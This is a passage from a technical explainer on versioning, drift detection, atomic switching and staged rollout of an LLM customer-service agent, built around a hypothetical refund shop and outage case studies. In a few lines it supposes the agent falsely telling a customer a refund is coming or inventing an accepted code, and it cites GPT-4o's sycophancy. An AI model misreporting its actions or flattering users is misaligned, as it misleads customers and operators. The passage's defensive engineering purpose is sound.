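Every action needs its own record of the session, the time, the tool call, its result and the hash of the manifest in use. An investigator can then trace a wrong refund to its session and manifest, and see who approved the manifest and on what evidence. Google Cloud's *Manage revisions and traffic* describes a simpler approach, in which customers track the agent's version number as metadata in their logs.

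Timestamps are a poor substitute for a manifest hash on every action. AWS suggests matching deployment times with changes in quality metrics, which can work if one version replaces another all at once. If versions 7 and 8 share the traffic for a week, a session's timestamp does not show which one handled it. AWS recommends separate metrics for each variant in such tests. With those hashes, the refund shop could check whether its 20 faulty sessions a day had all run on version 8 or some had run on an accidental mixture.

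Even a complete log would not be enough for the shop to work out why version 8 fails. OpenAI knew exactly what it had put into the sycophantic GPT-4o, but its explanation of the sycophancy was still only an informed guess. Logs are more useful for finding where something went wrong. Ge and colleagues report that users of Anthropic's research agent complained it was missing readily available information. The team could not tell whether the agent was writing poor queries, choosing bad sources or running into tool failures until it added tracing, a step-by-step record of each run in production.

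The shop has to experiment to find the cause. It could rerun the failing requests while returning one component at a time to its version 7 form. The manifests make this possible because they identify the exact parts to swap. But the model may not repeat the fault on every run, and if the new snapshot caused it, the shop cannot tell what changed by reading the weights.

### Detecting configuration drift

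An approved manifest is useful only if it matches what is running. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* lists typical causes of a mismatch: manual tweaks in one environment, guardrail settings changed during an incident, and experimental overrides that someone forgot to remove.

A program can detect drift by collecting the configuration from each running copy of the agent, computing its manifest and comparing the result with the approved one. AWS has tools that do this for servers and other infrastructure, and another service that logs who changed what. AWS acknowledges that the infrastructure tool often can't manage prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, so these need a separate store with access controls and approvals. It also recommends regularly taking and comparing snapshots of the development, test and production environments, because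 some differences build up over months. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP01 Establish consistent configuration management practices* adds an alert for when copies of the same agent run different versions, which usually means a release stopped halfway or someone forgot about an override.

The program should hash the standing instructions after the control code has assembled them but before it adds the customer's conversation, which differs every time. Checking only the prompt file would miss text that the control code adds later, as in xAI's account of Grok's failure in July 2025. The program should also fetch the descriptions of remote tools again and compare them, although this would still miss a change in a tool's behavior if its description stays the same.

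For hosted models, the shop can only look for indirect signs of a change. It might send the same test requests every day and watch for a shift in the answers. Answers vary from run to run, so this would catch a large change more readily than a small one.

AWS wants software to repair drift automatically. That suits a forgotten override, but some differences are deliberate. If an employee has just cut the refund limit to stop a fraud, a program that restores the approved limit ten minutes later would let the fraud resume. Employees who make emergency changes need a quick way to get them into the approved manifest, or at least a way to suspend the automatic repair.

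### What the platforms document

Several platforms now offer versioning for whole agents. They differ in what a version includes.

| Platform | What a version fixes | How to return to an earlier one | Gap to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness | Model, system prompt, tools, memory, limits, environment | Point a named endpoint at it | The default endpoint moves to every new version |
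| Google Cloud Agent Runtime | Packaged code, environment variables and other listed fields | Send traffic to an earlier active revision | Changes to unlisted fields affect every revision |
| Kindo | Steps, inputs, triggers, attached knowledge files | Restore it from the version history | Sharing and access settings stay as they are |

AWS comes closest to a full manifest. According to AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*, each update creates an immutable, self-contained version, and "endpoints" act as the pointers. A production endpoint stays on version 2 until someone moves it, even if the team has created version 3. The default endpoint moves to each new version automatically, so an operator that sends customers there releases every update to all of them at once. AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* describes the same arrangement for agents that AWS customers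 supply as containers.

Google Cloud calls its versions "revisions". Its list of versioned fields has no separate entry for a model or a prompt, so a revision saves these only if they are in the packaged code or the environment variables. When an operator changes a field that is not on the list, the change also applies to old revisions, so a revision number in a log does not always identify one exact configuration.

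Google's revisions can also become unavailable. If an operator attaches, changes or removes an Agent Gateway, a separate component that can be linked to an agent, Google permanently retires all earlier revisions from service. Google also deletes the oldest revisions that receive no traffic whenever an update would exceed the revision limit. This limit is 100 by default for new agents and can go up to 950. A version kept for rollback normally receives no traffic, so Google may delete it. A team that releases ten updates a day would reach the default limit in ten days. By contrast, Nix deletes a component only when no saved generation refers to it.

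Google keeps the full specification of a retired revision, and an operator can deploy a new revision with the same fields. Google states that reusing the same source-code location reproduces the same behaviour, but this is true only if nobody has since changed the code there. As with glibc, the specification identifies the code by a name rather than by a hash of its content.

Kindo's restore has a different weakness. It fails if the old version refers to a model, file or secret that has since been deleted, so the operator must recreate the missing item first. Kindo may also have pruned the version from its history, and it suggests keeping a second copy in Git that includes the access settings. After a restore, all automatic triggers stay off until someone turns them back on, so a months-old version cannot start acting on outside systems unnoticed. This precaution would suit other platforms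 too.

All of this is what the companies say their products do. Google's feature was still in preview when Dani posted *Revisions and traffic splitting on Agent Runtime* on Google's forum, and Dani advised readers to check the documentation before relying on it in production. AWS claims that teams with versioning and tested rollbacks recover in minutes while others spend hours debugging, but it gives no measurements. Independent research does not yet supply the missing evidence. Ge and colleagues found that controlled evaluations of methods for building agents were common, while evidence from sustained operation was more limited.

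An operator can gather some evidence itself. The shop could restore version 7 in a test environment, recompute its manifest and check that the hash is still a83f19. It could then run a few refund requests with known correct outcomes. The shop would discover a missing file or a retired model this way, before it needed version 7 in an emergency.

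## How can a running agent be switched without mixing old and new parts?

The refund shop has a manifest for each version and a pointer to the live one, so it can switch from version 7 to version 8 in a single step. But customers are talking to the agent during the switch, and some components may not follow the pointer. Database designers and researchers in dynamic software updating (replacing parts of a program while it runs) have worked on such problems for decades. Their evidence comes from proofs, prototypes and simulations of ordinary software, so we can only infer how it applies to agents.

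### What a database transaction guarantees

A transaction is a group of operations that a database treats as one. A bank transfer, for example, subtracts €50 from one account and adds €50 to another. Engineers want a transaction to have four properties, known by their initials as ACID, and each has a counterpart in a configuration change.

- Atomicity means that either every operation takes effect or none does, so the €50 can't leave one account without reaching the other. For the shop, the new prompt, model snapshot and refund tool go live together or not at all.
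- Consistency means that the transaction leaves the database in a state that obeys its written rules, such as a ban on negative balances. The shop's rules might require that every tool named in the instructions exists, that each tool's description matches the inputs it accepts, and that the model supports the chosen settings.
- Isolation means that transactions running at the same time do not affect one another through half-finished work. A customer's session should run on version 7 or version 8, never on a switch in progress.
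- Durability means that a completed transaction survives a crash. If a server restarts ten minutes after the release, it should load version 8 and not an old copy from its cache.

Isolation also matters when two engineers make changes at once. Suppose both start from version 7, and one releases a new prompt and the other a new tool. The later release would undo the earlier one without anyone noticing. The software can prevent this by moving the pointer only if it still refers to the version the candidate was built from.

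### A failed switch and its repair

Suppose the new required field in version 8's refund tool is a reason code, and the reworded prompt line tells the model to give one with every refund. The shop updates its prompt store at 10:00:00 and its tools 40 seconds later. About nine sessions start in between. They contain the new instruction but the old tool schema (the formal description of the tool's inputs), which has no field for a reason code. The model adds a reason code as instructed, the old tool rejects the unexpected field, and the refund fails.

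An ordinary program would stop with an error at this point, but a model might drop the field and try again, or tell the customer that the refund is on its way. Updating the tool first would not help, because the model would then have to fill in a required field without instructions on which codes to use. It might invent a code that the tool accepts, which would be harder to notice than a failed call.

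To fix the process, the shop prepares all of version 8 beside version 7, as Nix does with its generations. It then validates the whole set by checking the manifest against the rules and running a few test refunds. It moves the pointer to version 8 only after the set passes.

Even then, a session that began on version 7 would pick up version 8 halfway through if the control code looked up the pointer at every turn. The control code should read the pointer once, when the session starts, and keep that manifest's hash until the session ends, which is called binding the session to a version. Zhang and colleagues also treat publishing a version and binding its users to it as separate events.

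### Two-phase commit

A single pointer works only if the control code finds every component through it. In a larger company, the payments team may run the refund tool and the security team may store the permissions, each with its own record of which version is live. The classic way to make separate systems change together is two-phase commit, in which one program, the coordinator, manages the change across the other systems, called participants.

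1. The coordinator sends the change to every participant. Each one installs version 8 without using it, saves a note that it is ready and votes yes. If it can't do this, it votes no.
2. If every vote is yes, the coordinator saves the decision to commit and tells all the participants to switch. If any vote is no, or is still missing after a time limit, it tells them to abandon the change.

If the payments service stops responding before it votes, the coordinator abandons the change and the shop stays on version 7. If it fails after voting yes, the coordinator may already have told the prompt store to switch. The coordinator then has to keep resending the decision until the payments service recovers, and sessions on version 8 can't make refunds in the meantime. A coordinator failure is worse, because a participant that has voted yes but received no decision has to wait for the coordinator to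 return. It can't safely switch or back out, since the other participants may have done the opposite.

Two-phase commit also guarantees only that the participants reach the same decision, not that they act on it at the same instant. The prompt store might switch half a second before the payments service, briefly recreating the original failure. Databases avoid this by locking the affected records until the change is complete, but a shop that locked its refund tool would keep customers waiting.

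An agent's operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the preparation phase and replacing the second phase with a move of the pointer. Every system installs version 8 beside version 7 and confirms that it can serve both. The shop then moves its pointer. Each call carries the manifest hash of its session, so the payments service can select the right version of the tool. A participant that doesn't respond during preparation only delays the release. An outside model provider won't take part in the vote, but the shop can check that both snapshots respond before it moves the pointer.

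### Sessions in flight

If the average refund session lasts five minutes, about 70 are running at any moment. In *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues define correctness in a way that covers these sessions. Work that ends before the update must meet the old specification, work that begins afterwards must meet the new one, and work that spans the update may meet either. An operator can therefore let these sessions finish on the old version, switch them at a safe point, or stop and restart them.

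#### Finishing on the old version

Both versions run for a while. New sessions go to version 8, and those that began on version 7 stay there until they end. *Change Is the Only Constant* (Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi, 2022) compared this strategy with others by simulating 106 business workflows over two weeks. A new run of each workflow started every 66 seconds on average and took about 16 minutes if no updates interfered. The results below are averages over several rules for deciding when an update is safe.

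| Strategy | Wait before the update could start | Delay to each workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a safe moment to occur by chance | 40 hours | 0.4 minutes |
| Hold back new workflows | 11.4 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Hold back individual tasks | 6.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Run both versions | 0.5 minutes | None |

Running both versions was clearly best for the people waiting. The row for individual tasks leaves out one rule that, combined with that strategy, permanently halted 47.2% of the workflows. The simulation assumed that two versions of the software could run at once, which is often the difficult part. For example, both versions of the refund tool write to the same payments database, so the database has to accept refunds with and without a reason code.

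The other drawback gets worse the longer an agent works. The shop could retire version 7 within the hour. But if an agent works for five days at a time and its operator releases an update every day, up to six versions will be running at once. The operator has to maintain all of them, and the oldest sessions will be missing up to five days of fixes.

Some repairs can't wait that long. If the shop discovers that fraudsters are exploiting version 7, it needs to lower the refund limit in every session immediately. It could keep a short list of emergency overrides that can only remove permissions and that apply to every session, whichever version it is bound to. An override might unexpectedly block a refund in a version 7 session, but that is a smaller risk than letting the fraud continue.

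#### Switching at a safe point

Replacing a component whenever it is idle can break a task that is still in progress. Baresi and colleagues show this with a website whose portal gets a security token from a login component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the login component to verify it. The login component is idle between issuing the token and verifying it. If the operator installs a version with a different encryption method during that time, the new version can't verify the old token, even though either version could have handled both steps by itself.

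Researchers have proposed several stricter conditions. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, wanted rules for change that did not depend on what a particular application was doing. Their condition, quiescence, requires a component to be idle, with no current or new work calling on it until the update is complete. The operator must let all work that might use the component finish and hold back new work. Wermelinger, who adopted the approach, describes it as "freezing" part of the system. If the shop's longest session takes half an hour, about 400 customers would be waiting by the time it ended. If an agent's task takes days, new work would be blocked for that long.

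In *Tranquility*, Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007) argued that quiescence was stricter than necessary. Under their weaker condition, tranquillity, an operator may replace an idle component if the task that calls it has either finished with it or not yet used it. They considered only direct calls, assuming that whatever happens inside a called component is independent of the caller. That assumption fails in the login example. The portal has finished with the login component and the processing component has not yet called it, so tranquillity would allow the harmful update.

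Baresi and colleagues' own condition, version consistency, closes this gap. It requires a request and all the work that follows from it, directly or indirectly, to use either the old version of a component or the new one, but not both. To check this, the system records which components each request has already used and which it might still use. A component can be replaced when it is idle and no request that has already used it might use it again.

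For most updates to an agent, this condition leaves no safe point within a session. The model and the instructions are in use from the first turn to the last. The refund tool's schema is also in the text from the start, even if the model never calls the tool. Baresi and colleagues suggest treating components that change together as one "virtual" component. By that rule, every session that began on version 7 has already used the parts that version 8 replaces and will use them again at its next turn, so it must finish on version 7.

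This rule has exceptions. If the shop rebuilds only its index of help articles, a session that has not yet searched them can safely use the new index. Sokolowski and colleagues also relax the rule for updates that do not affect what a program does, such as renaming a variable or correcting documentation. They found that this reduced the delay to workflows by 47.8% compared with version consistency, assuming that 90% of updates were of this kind. Agents would benefit less, because even a small correction to a tool's documentation might change how a model behaves. The model receives every word of the documentation, whereas a compiler ignores comments.

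Waiting for a safe point can also take too long. In *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*, Hayden, Saur and colleagues cite earlier warnings that an update could wait indefinitely if every part of a program has to pause at a safe point.

The operator of a long-running agent can create a safe point instead. At a milestone, the agent stops and the control code saves the results so far, the remaining tasks and a list of completed actions. A new session then starts from that record on the new version. Baresi and colleagues include such a step in their definition of an update, as a function that converts the old component's state into a starting state for the new one. In ordinary software, a programmer can specify which values to carry over, but an agent's important information is scattered through a long conversation, and a summary may omit something that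 matters days later.

#### Stopping and restarting

The simplest option is to stop every session and restart it on the new version, which leaves no mix of old and new parts. Sokolowski and colleagues note that many web applications accept broken requests during updates because retrying them wastes little. Retrying wastes more when the work is longer or uses more resources.

| | Refund session of five minutes | Five-day task, updated after three days |
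|---|---|---|
| Finish on the old version | Old version runs for a few more minutes | Old version runs for two more days |
| Switch at a safe point | Rarely worth the effort | Loses whatever the saved record omits |
| Stop and restart | Customer repeats the request | Repeats up to three days of work |

A restarted agent may also repeat actions that already took effect. If the shop stops a session just after a refund, the new session could issue the refund again unless the payments service recognises the order and rejects the duplicate.

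It would be reasonable to let short sessions finish and to split long tasks into stages with a planned handover between them. Restarting is best kept for when the old version is too dangerous to leave running.

### Why no program can approve every live update

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) showed in *A formal framework for on-line software version change* that the validity of an online change is undecidable. This means no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether an update is safe to install at a given moment.

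Baresi and colleagues prove a version of the result with a very small system. One component calls a function g twice, first with 2 and then with the value the first call returned. The specification requires a final answer of 0. The old g always returns 0. The new one, g′, returns 1 when given 2 and returns 0 when given 1. For any other input, it runs an arbitrary program h and then returns 0.

- All old: g(g(2)) = g(0) = 0
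- All new: g′(g′(2)) = g′(1) = 0
- Update between the calls: g′(g(2)) = g′(0), which runs h

Both versions are correct, and the component is idle when the update arrives. But g′ now receives 0, an input it would never receive in the all-new system, and the calculation finishes only if h does. Software that could judge every such update could therefore determine whether any given program h finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

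The result does not rule out proving that a particular update is safe. It means that a general checker has to rely on conditions, such as version consistency, that guarantee safety but also reject some harmless updates. These guarantees depend on assumptions, and several of them fit agents poorly:

- The old and new versions are each correct when they run alone. For an agent, this is usually the main thing in doubt.
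- Separate requests do not interfere with one another. Two refund sessions may read and change the same notes on a customer, so a note written under version 8 can affect a session still bound to version 7.
- All work ends in bounded time. An agent needs an explicit limit to ensure this.
- The system has an estimate of what each request might still use. An overestimate is safe but delays updates. Because the model chooses its own tool calls, the estimate has to include every permitted tool until the session ends.
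- The connections between components stay the same. An update that gives the agent a new tool breaks this assumption.

### Agents that exchange messages

The problem in the login example becomes more common when several agents work together. Suppose the refund agent requests a customer assessment from a fraud agent and passes the result to a payments agent, which later requests confirmation from the fraud agent. If the shop updates the fraud agent between those two requests, the new version has to interpret the old version's assessment.

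Ordinary software often fails visibly in such cases, as the login component does when it can't verify a token, but agents that exchange plain text may continue without an error. If the old fraud agent rated risk from 1 to 5 and the new one rates it from 1 to 10, a rating of 4 changes from high to fairly low. The message still looks valid, so the payments agent may approve a refund it should have stopped.

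If one company runs all the agents, it can extend session binding to the whole group. Baresi and colleagues give each request an identifier and attach it to all the work that follows from that request. The shop could do the same and attach the manifest hash to each message. The manifest would also list the other agents' versions, so the fraud agent would use its old version for any refund that began under the old manifest. Testing every mixture of versions instead would soon become impractical, since ten agents with two versions each can form 1,024 combinations.

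Agents that belong to different companies can't share a pointer, so their operators have to make each change compatible with the version before it. Sokolowski and colleagues mention a pattern called parallel change, which replaces one unsafe change to an interface with a series of safe ones. To introduce the reason code, the shop would first add it as an optional field and require it only once every agent that requests refunds fills it in. For the new risk scale, the fraud agent could send both ratings under different names until no agent uses the old one. This takes longer than a single switch, but the companies don't have to act at the same time.

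### When the parts fit but the agent misbehaves

The comparison with databases does not hold for consistency. A database can refuse a transfer that would make a balance negative, because someone has written that rule in a form the software can check. The shop can also check that a tool's schema matches its inputs. But it has no equivalent rule for whether the agent will interpret the returns policy correctly, and fully compatible components can still produce the wrong behaviour.

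Ordinary software has this problem too. McCamant and Ernst (2003), in *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades*, developed a way to test whether a supposedly compatible replacement might change a system's behaviour. Their method takes into account how the system uses the component, because the same upgrade can be desirable in one context and undesirable in another. With an agent, the context includes a model whose response to a change is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that a revised tool may give the agent different evidence for its later reasoning, even if the agent calls the tool in the same way.

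Suppose version 8 passes every check, the pointer moves in one step and every session stays bound to its version. The new model snapshot might still misread the returns deadline in one session in a thousand and refuse a refund the customer is owed. This error involves no old part, so none of the methods for preventing mixtures would catch it. Because the switch is immediate, every new customer is exposed to the fault from the start.

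## What stages should a change pass before every user gets it?

Companies that run ordinary software have caused worldwide outages by updating every machine at once, and their postmortems are the best evidence for releasing a configuration in stages. The evidence on agents is thinner, consisting mostly of company accounts and one experiment with simulated robots.

### Two configuration files that went everywhere at once

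On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. It released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*. Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and it took until July 29 for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

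CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released its configuration files without these stages because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file format that had 21 input fields and a program that supplied only 20 values. All the tests and earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first with a specific matching criterion in that field. CrowdStrike's validator, which also assumed 21 inputs, let the file through. Four earlier releases had gone well and added to the company's confidence, but none had run the faulty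 code.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers changed permissions in a database, which made a query return duplicate rows. The query generated a list of features for the company's bot-detection model, normally about 60. With the duplicates, the file exceeded the limit of 200 features, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it loaded the file. Most traffic recovered about three hours after the first errors.

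The engineers were making the database change gradually. Every five minutes, the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, and Cloudflare sent each file to its whole network. The network kept recovering and failing again, so engineers at first suspected an attack. Staging the database change gave no protection because the resulting files weren't staged, and it made the fault harder to diagnose. The refund shop would have the same problem if it rebuilt its search index gradually while every session read from that index.

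InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare's configuration system used to spread changes worldwide within seconds. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a replacement system now packages most configuration changes and releases them gradually, with automatic health checks and rollback. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one.

Both faults crashed machines, so a small first stage would probably have exposed them within minutes. An agent that misreads the returns policy keeps running and sounds just as confident, so its operator needs stages that can reveal faults that don't cause crashes.

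### Seven stages for the refund agent

The shop could take version 8 through the following stages.

| Stage | What the candidate works on | Who or what may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Static checks | Nothing; software inspects its manifest | The checking software |
| Replay | Recorded sessions | The software, for known failures; a reviewer, for the rest |
| Sandbox | Simulated customers and payments | Testers and security staff |
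| Shadow run | Live sessions, without any effect on them | The reviewer who compares the two versions |
| Canary release | A small share of real sessions | Automatic limits, the engineer on duty, customer-service staff |
| Wider release | A growing share of real sessions | The same, plus the payments team |
| Full commitment | All sessions, with version 7 removed | The manager responsible for the agent |

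Stopping a release should require less authority than advancing it. A customer-service employee who sees three strange refusals should be able to pause the canary without proving that version 8 caused them. The engineer who proposed the change should not be able to override that pause alone. False alarms will delay some good updates, so the shop should record every pause and its outcome to learn whose warnings tend to be right.

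#### Static checks

Static checks examine the configuration without running the model. They can catch a misspelled tool name, a retired model snapshot, or a permission that version 7 did not have. A Facebook engineer writing in ACM Queue recommends storing configuration in a structured format so that software can reject a wrong field name or a word where a number belongs. For version 8, the checks would catch a manifest that combined the new instructions with the old refund tool.

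These checks can pass a bad change if their rules are flawed, as CrowdStrike's validator did. They also can't predict how a model will interpret a sentence in its instructions.

#### Replay and sandbox

In a replay, the shop gives version 8 the requests from recorded sessions and compares its decisions with version 7's, or with those that employees later judged correct. The recordings contain problems that engineers would not invent, because real customers are vague and angry, and they change their minds. The shop can also keep every session that went wrong as a permanent test. A replay will not show how version 8 handles new kinds of requests, such as questions about a product that went on sale yesterday.

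Recordings also contain only the results of tool calls that version 7 made. If version 8 looks up a different order, the recording will have no result for that lookup.

A sandbox can answer such calls because it imitates the shop, with invented orders and simulated customers. Version 8 can complete a whole session there, and testers can make the payment service slow, return contradictory data, or have a simulated customer try to talk the agent into an improper refund. The sandbox is therefore the right stage to look for dangerous actions and for faults that develop over many steps, although it misses whatever its builders did not think to simulate.

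#### Why shadow runs drift away from reality

In a shadow run, version 8 receives live sessions while only version 7's actions take effect. This works well for software that gives one answer per request. For example, the old and new versions of a search engine can rank results for the same query, and engineers can compare the two lists. But an agent's session has many steps, and each depends on the previous ones.

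Suppose a customer writes that a jacket arrived torn. Version 7 asks for a photo, and the customer sends one. Version 8 would have asked for the order number, so the photo doesn't answer its question, and nobody knows how the customer would have replied.

Tools cause similar trouble. If version 8 tries to refund €80, the shop must block the payment and can return a fake confirmation. But if version 8 then looks up the order in the real database, it finds no refund and may try to pay again. The log would then show a double payment that could not have happened this way with real payments.

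The versions are more likely to diverge in longer sessions. If they have a 10% chance of diverging at each step, only about 35% of sessions will still match after ten steps (0.9¹⁰), and about 12% after twenty.

The shop can limit the problem by comparing one decision at a time. At each turn, the shop gives version 8 the conversation as version 7 actually conducted it, has it propose the next step, and discards the proposal. This shows how version 8 would continue from version 7's position, but not how the conversation would go if version 8 handled all of it. Alternatively, the shop can let version 8 continue with a simulated customer from the point where the two versions diverge, which makes the rest of the session a sandbox test.

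Shadow runs are still useful for catching faults that appear early in a session, such as a misread deadline, and for checking speed and cost on current traffic. They roughly double model costs during the test. The shop should also withhold payment and email credentials from the shadow run, because an instruction not to use them might fail.

#### Canary release

In a canary release, version 8 talks to real customers and its actions take effect, so the shop can see for the first time how people respond to it. The usual limit is a share of traffic, and 1% would give version 8 about 200 sessions a day.

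A traffic limit alone can leave a lot at risk. If the agent may pay up to €300 in each session, 200 sessions could cost the shop €60,000 in a day. The shop can add other limits:

- **Permissions:** Version 8 may pay refunds of up to €50 alone. An employee confirms anything larger before the money moves.
- **Tools:** Version 8 can look up orders and pay refunds, but it can't yet close customer accounts.
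- **Spending:** Version 8 may pay out €1,000 a day in total, after which new sessions go to version 7.

Asking an employee to confirm every payment is a good first step after the shadow run. Customers now respond to version 8's own messages, so the conversation no longer diverges from the one it would have had, and the employee can still stop a payment, the action that would do the most harm. However, employees who confirm 200 sensible refunds a day may stop reading them carefully.

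These limits also restrict what the shop can learn from the canary. If a version can pay at most €50 on its own, its results don't show how it would handle €300 unsupervised. Raising the limit changes the permissions, and therefore the manifest, so the shop should treat each increase as another release step and watch the results before the next one.

It also matters which customers get a change first. Cloudflare starts with its free customers when it updates the system that runs customers' programs, which protects those who depend on it most. But free customers may not use the features that would break for others. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* says that Facebook's parent company instead sends a new configuration value to one randomly chosen data centre. The company has more than 20 data centre regions and can lose one without significant harm to its services. A random group's experience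 is more representative of everyone else's. The refund shop could choose customers at random but leave out those with very expensive orders until a later step. It should keep each customer on one version for the whole period, because someone who comes back the next day might otherwise get a different policy.

A faulty change can still pass the canary stage. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well with its first group of users. At 200 sessions a day, the refund agent's rare fault would appear only about once every five days, and an employee might take it for an ordinary mistake.

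#### Wider release and full commitment

The shop then raises version 8's share to perhaps 5%, 25% and 100%, waiting at each step. Some faults depend on scale. Suppose version 8 passes 10% of its sessions to employees, compared with 5% under version 7. This adds ten cases a day in the canary, which nobody would notice, but 1,000 a day at full scale, and customers wait for days. Fraudsters are also more likely to find and share a phrase that works on version 8 once most sessions use that version.

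Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic kept old and new versions of its research agent running side by side and gradually moved traffic from the old to the new, so that updates did not disrupt unfinished work. CrowdStrike now releases each new configuration file to one group of computers, or "ring", at a time and gathers data after each step before continuing.

After every user gets the new version, the shop can still return to version 7 by moving a pointer, as long as version 7 is still installed. The shop fully commits when it removes version 7 and drops support for refund calls without a reason code. Before doing so, it should wait for the slowest results that matter, such as payment disputes that customers raise weeks later. If the provider is about to retire version 7's model, the shop may have to commit sooner or prepare another fallback first. Even a long wait will miss faults that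 appear only at certain times of year, such as during the returns after Christmas.

### An experiment with planted faults

Few researchers have tested a whole sequence of stages. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) tested one on a simulated robot arm that had to grasp, align and place objects. Each skill was a separate module with its own versions. For each skill, the researchers made six harmless upgrades and eight faulty ones. They compared a robot that never changed, one that installed every upgrade immediately, and one that put each upgrade through a staged process.

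The staged process used four compatibility checks:

- **Interface:** Can the rest of the system still call the new version correctly?
- **Policy:** Do the existing rules and permissions cover everything it might do?
- **Behaviour:** How do its success rate, speed, retries, rule violations and other irregularities compare with those of the old version?
- **Recovery:** If it fails, can the system still stop safely or return to the old version?

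The process had seven stages: registration of the candidate, the compatibility checks, a sandbox, a shadow run, activation under set conditions, monitoring, and rollback with an audit record. Unlike the refund agent's seven stages, these did not include a canary that handles a share of the work, because two versions can't control the same robot arm at once. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about canaries.

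| Final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Task runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The paper describes the size of the experiment inconsistently. The abstract gives 15 seeds, each fixing the random events in one run, and six rounds of upgrades, while the protocol gives five seeds and eight rounds. The results table for this comparison matches the abstract, so the figures above come from 15 runs. The tables for screening, rollback, deployment settings and the removal of individual stages have five seeds, and no results table has eight rounds.

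The 60% mostly reflects how many faults the researchers planted. Eight of every 14 candidates (57%) were faulty, so a robot that installs everything would end up with roughly that proportion of unsafe upgrades. The spread of the results implies that the final upgrade was unsafe in nine of the 15 runs. The zero for staged upgrades is more informative, because the process did keep those faults out.

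Immediate upgrades raised task success by 7.4 percentage points over no upgrades, while staged upgrades raised it by only 1.9. The 5.5-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), and the experiment was too small to measure it well, but Qin and colleagues think the extra caution may have reduced the gains.

The initial checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 harmless ones. According to the paper, later stages caught the remaining six. The initial checks' performance depended heavily on their thresholds. They caught only 37.5% of the faulty candidates with thresholds 10% looser, and all of them with thresholds 10% tighter.

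Shadow runs found 40% of the regressions detected in the sandbox and shadow stages. The sandbox completely missed one type, in which the new version kept retrying a movement. The result supports having both stages, but it probably overstates what a shadow run can do for the refund agent. The robot's new version ran in a parallel simulator, where it could apparently carry out its own movements, but a shop has no simulated copy of its customers.

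The researchers also disturbed the robot after activation, for example by adding noise to its sensors. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.8% of cases according to the abstract and 79.6% according to the results table. About one attempt in five failed, even though the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed both the faults and the checks. They planted faults in interfaces, permissions, behaviour and recovery, then tested for problems in those four areas. They acknowledge this and say that naturally occurring training faults would be a better test. The experiment shows that the stages can work together as intended, but it gives little evidence of how many real faults they would catch in a language-model agent.

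### Matching the stages to the risk

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reports that thousands of engineers changed Facebook's configuration thousands of times a day, and that configuration errors were a major cause of outages. No company could give each of those changes two weeks of human review, so an operator has to decide which changes need the full sequence and automate as much of the rest as it can.

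The stages a change must pass should depend on the worst action the changed agent could take, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could reach, and how soon the shop would notice. These are better criteria than the length of the edit, since one sentence about the length of replies was enough to make Claude Code worse. The shop might use three tiers.

| Risk | Example | Stages | Who approves the wider release |
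|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no new powers, and mistakes are easy to correct | A new greeting | Static checks, replay, a canary of a few hours | Software, if every limit holds |
| Medium: the same powers, used differently | Version 8 | All seven, over several weeks | A second engineer |
| High: new powers, or effects that nobody can undo | A refund limit of €2,000 instead of €300 | All seven, with an employee confirming each large refund at first | The payments manager and a security reviewer |

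A release with several changes belongs in the tier of its riskiest part. The shop could also split version 8 into three releases, each with its own manifest and tests. The first would add the reason code, initially as an optional field, the second would change the model, and the third would change the instructions. If customers complained, the shop would know which change to suspect. But three releases take longer than one, and some changes, such as a new model and the instructions written for it, may only work well together.

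Risk also depends on where the agent works. Qin and colleagues tested their process in simulation under three sets of rules, which were loosest for simulated robots, stricter for real robots, and strictest for workspaces shared with people. The process blocked every faulty upgrade in all three settings, but it also seems to have rejected most of the harmless ones, from 54% under the loosest rules to 64% under the strictest. The paper labels these figures as faulty upgrades accepted, but its text describes them as rejections, and the process accepted no faulty upgrades. An operator with rules this strict would need to let its engineers appeal rejections, or they would start looking for ways around the process.

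A team can stage its releases and still release often. Cloudflare began more than 50 releases of one system within seven days, often with several in progress at once. It updates the least critical parts quickly and the most critical ones more slowly. Overlapping releases work well when software can automatically detect a fault and trace it to the release that caused it. They would be riskier for an agent whose faults show up as vague complaints.

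### When a fix cannot wait

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had good reason to send out files quickly, because attackers change their methods and customers remain exposed until the defence arrives. Releasing an agent's update slowly can be just as harmful. If fraudsters have found a way to make the refund agent pay them, every hour the fix spends in the canary stage leaves most sessions open to the same fraud.

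The shop can compare the cost of waiting with the harm that a stage might prevent. It makes sense to skip the stage if

r × t > p × H

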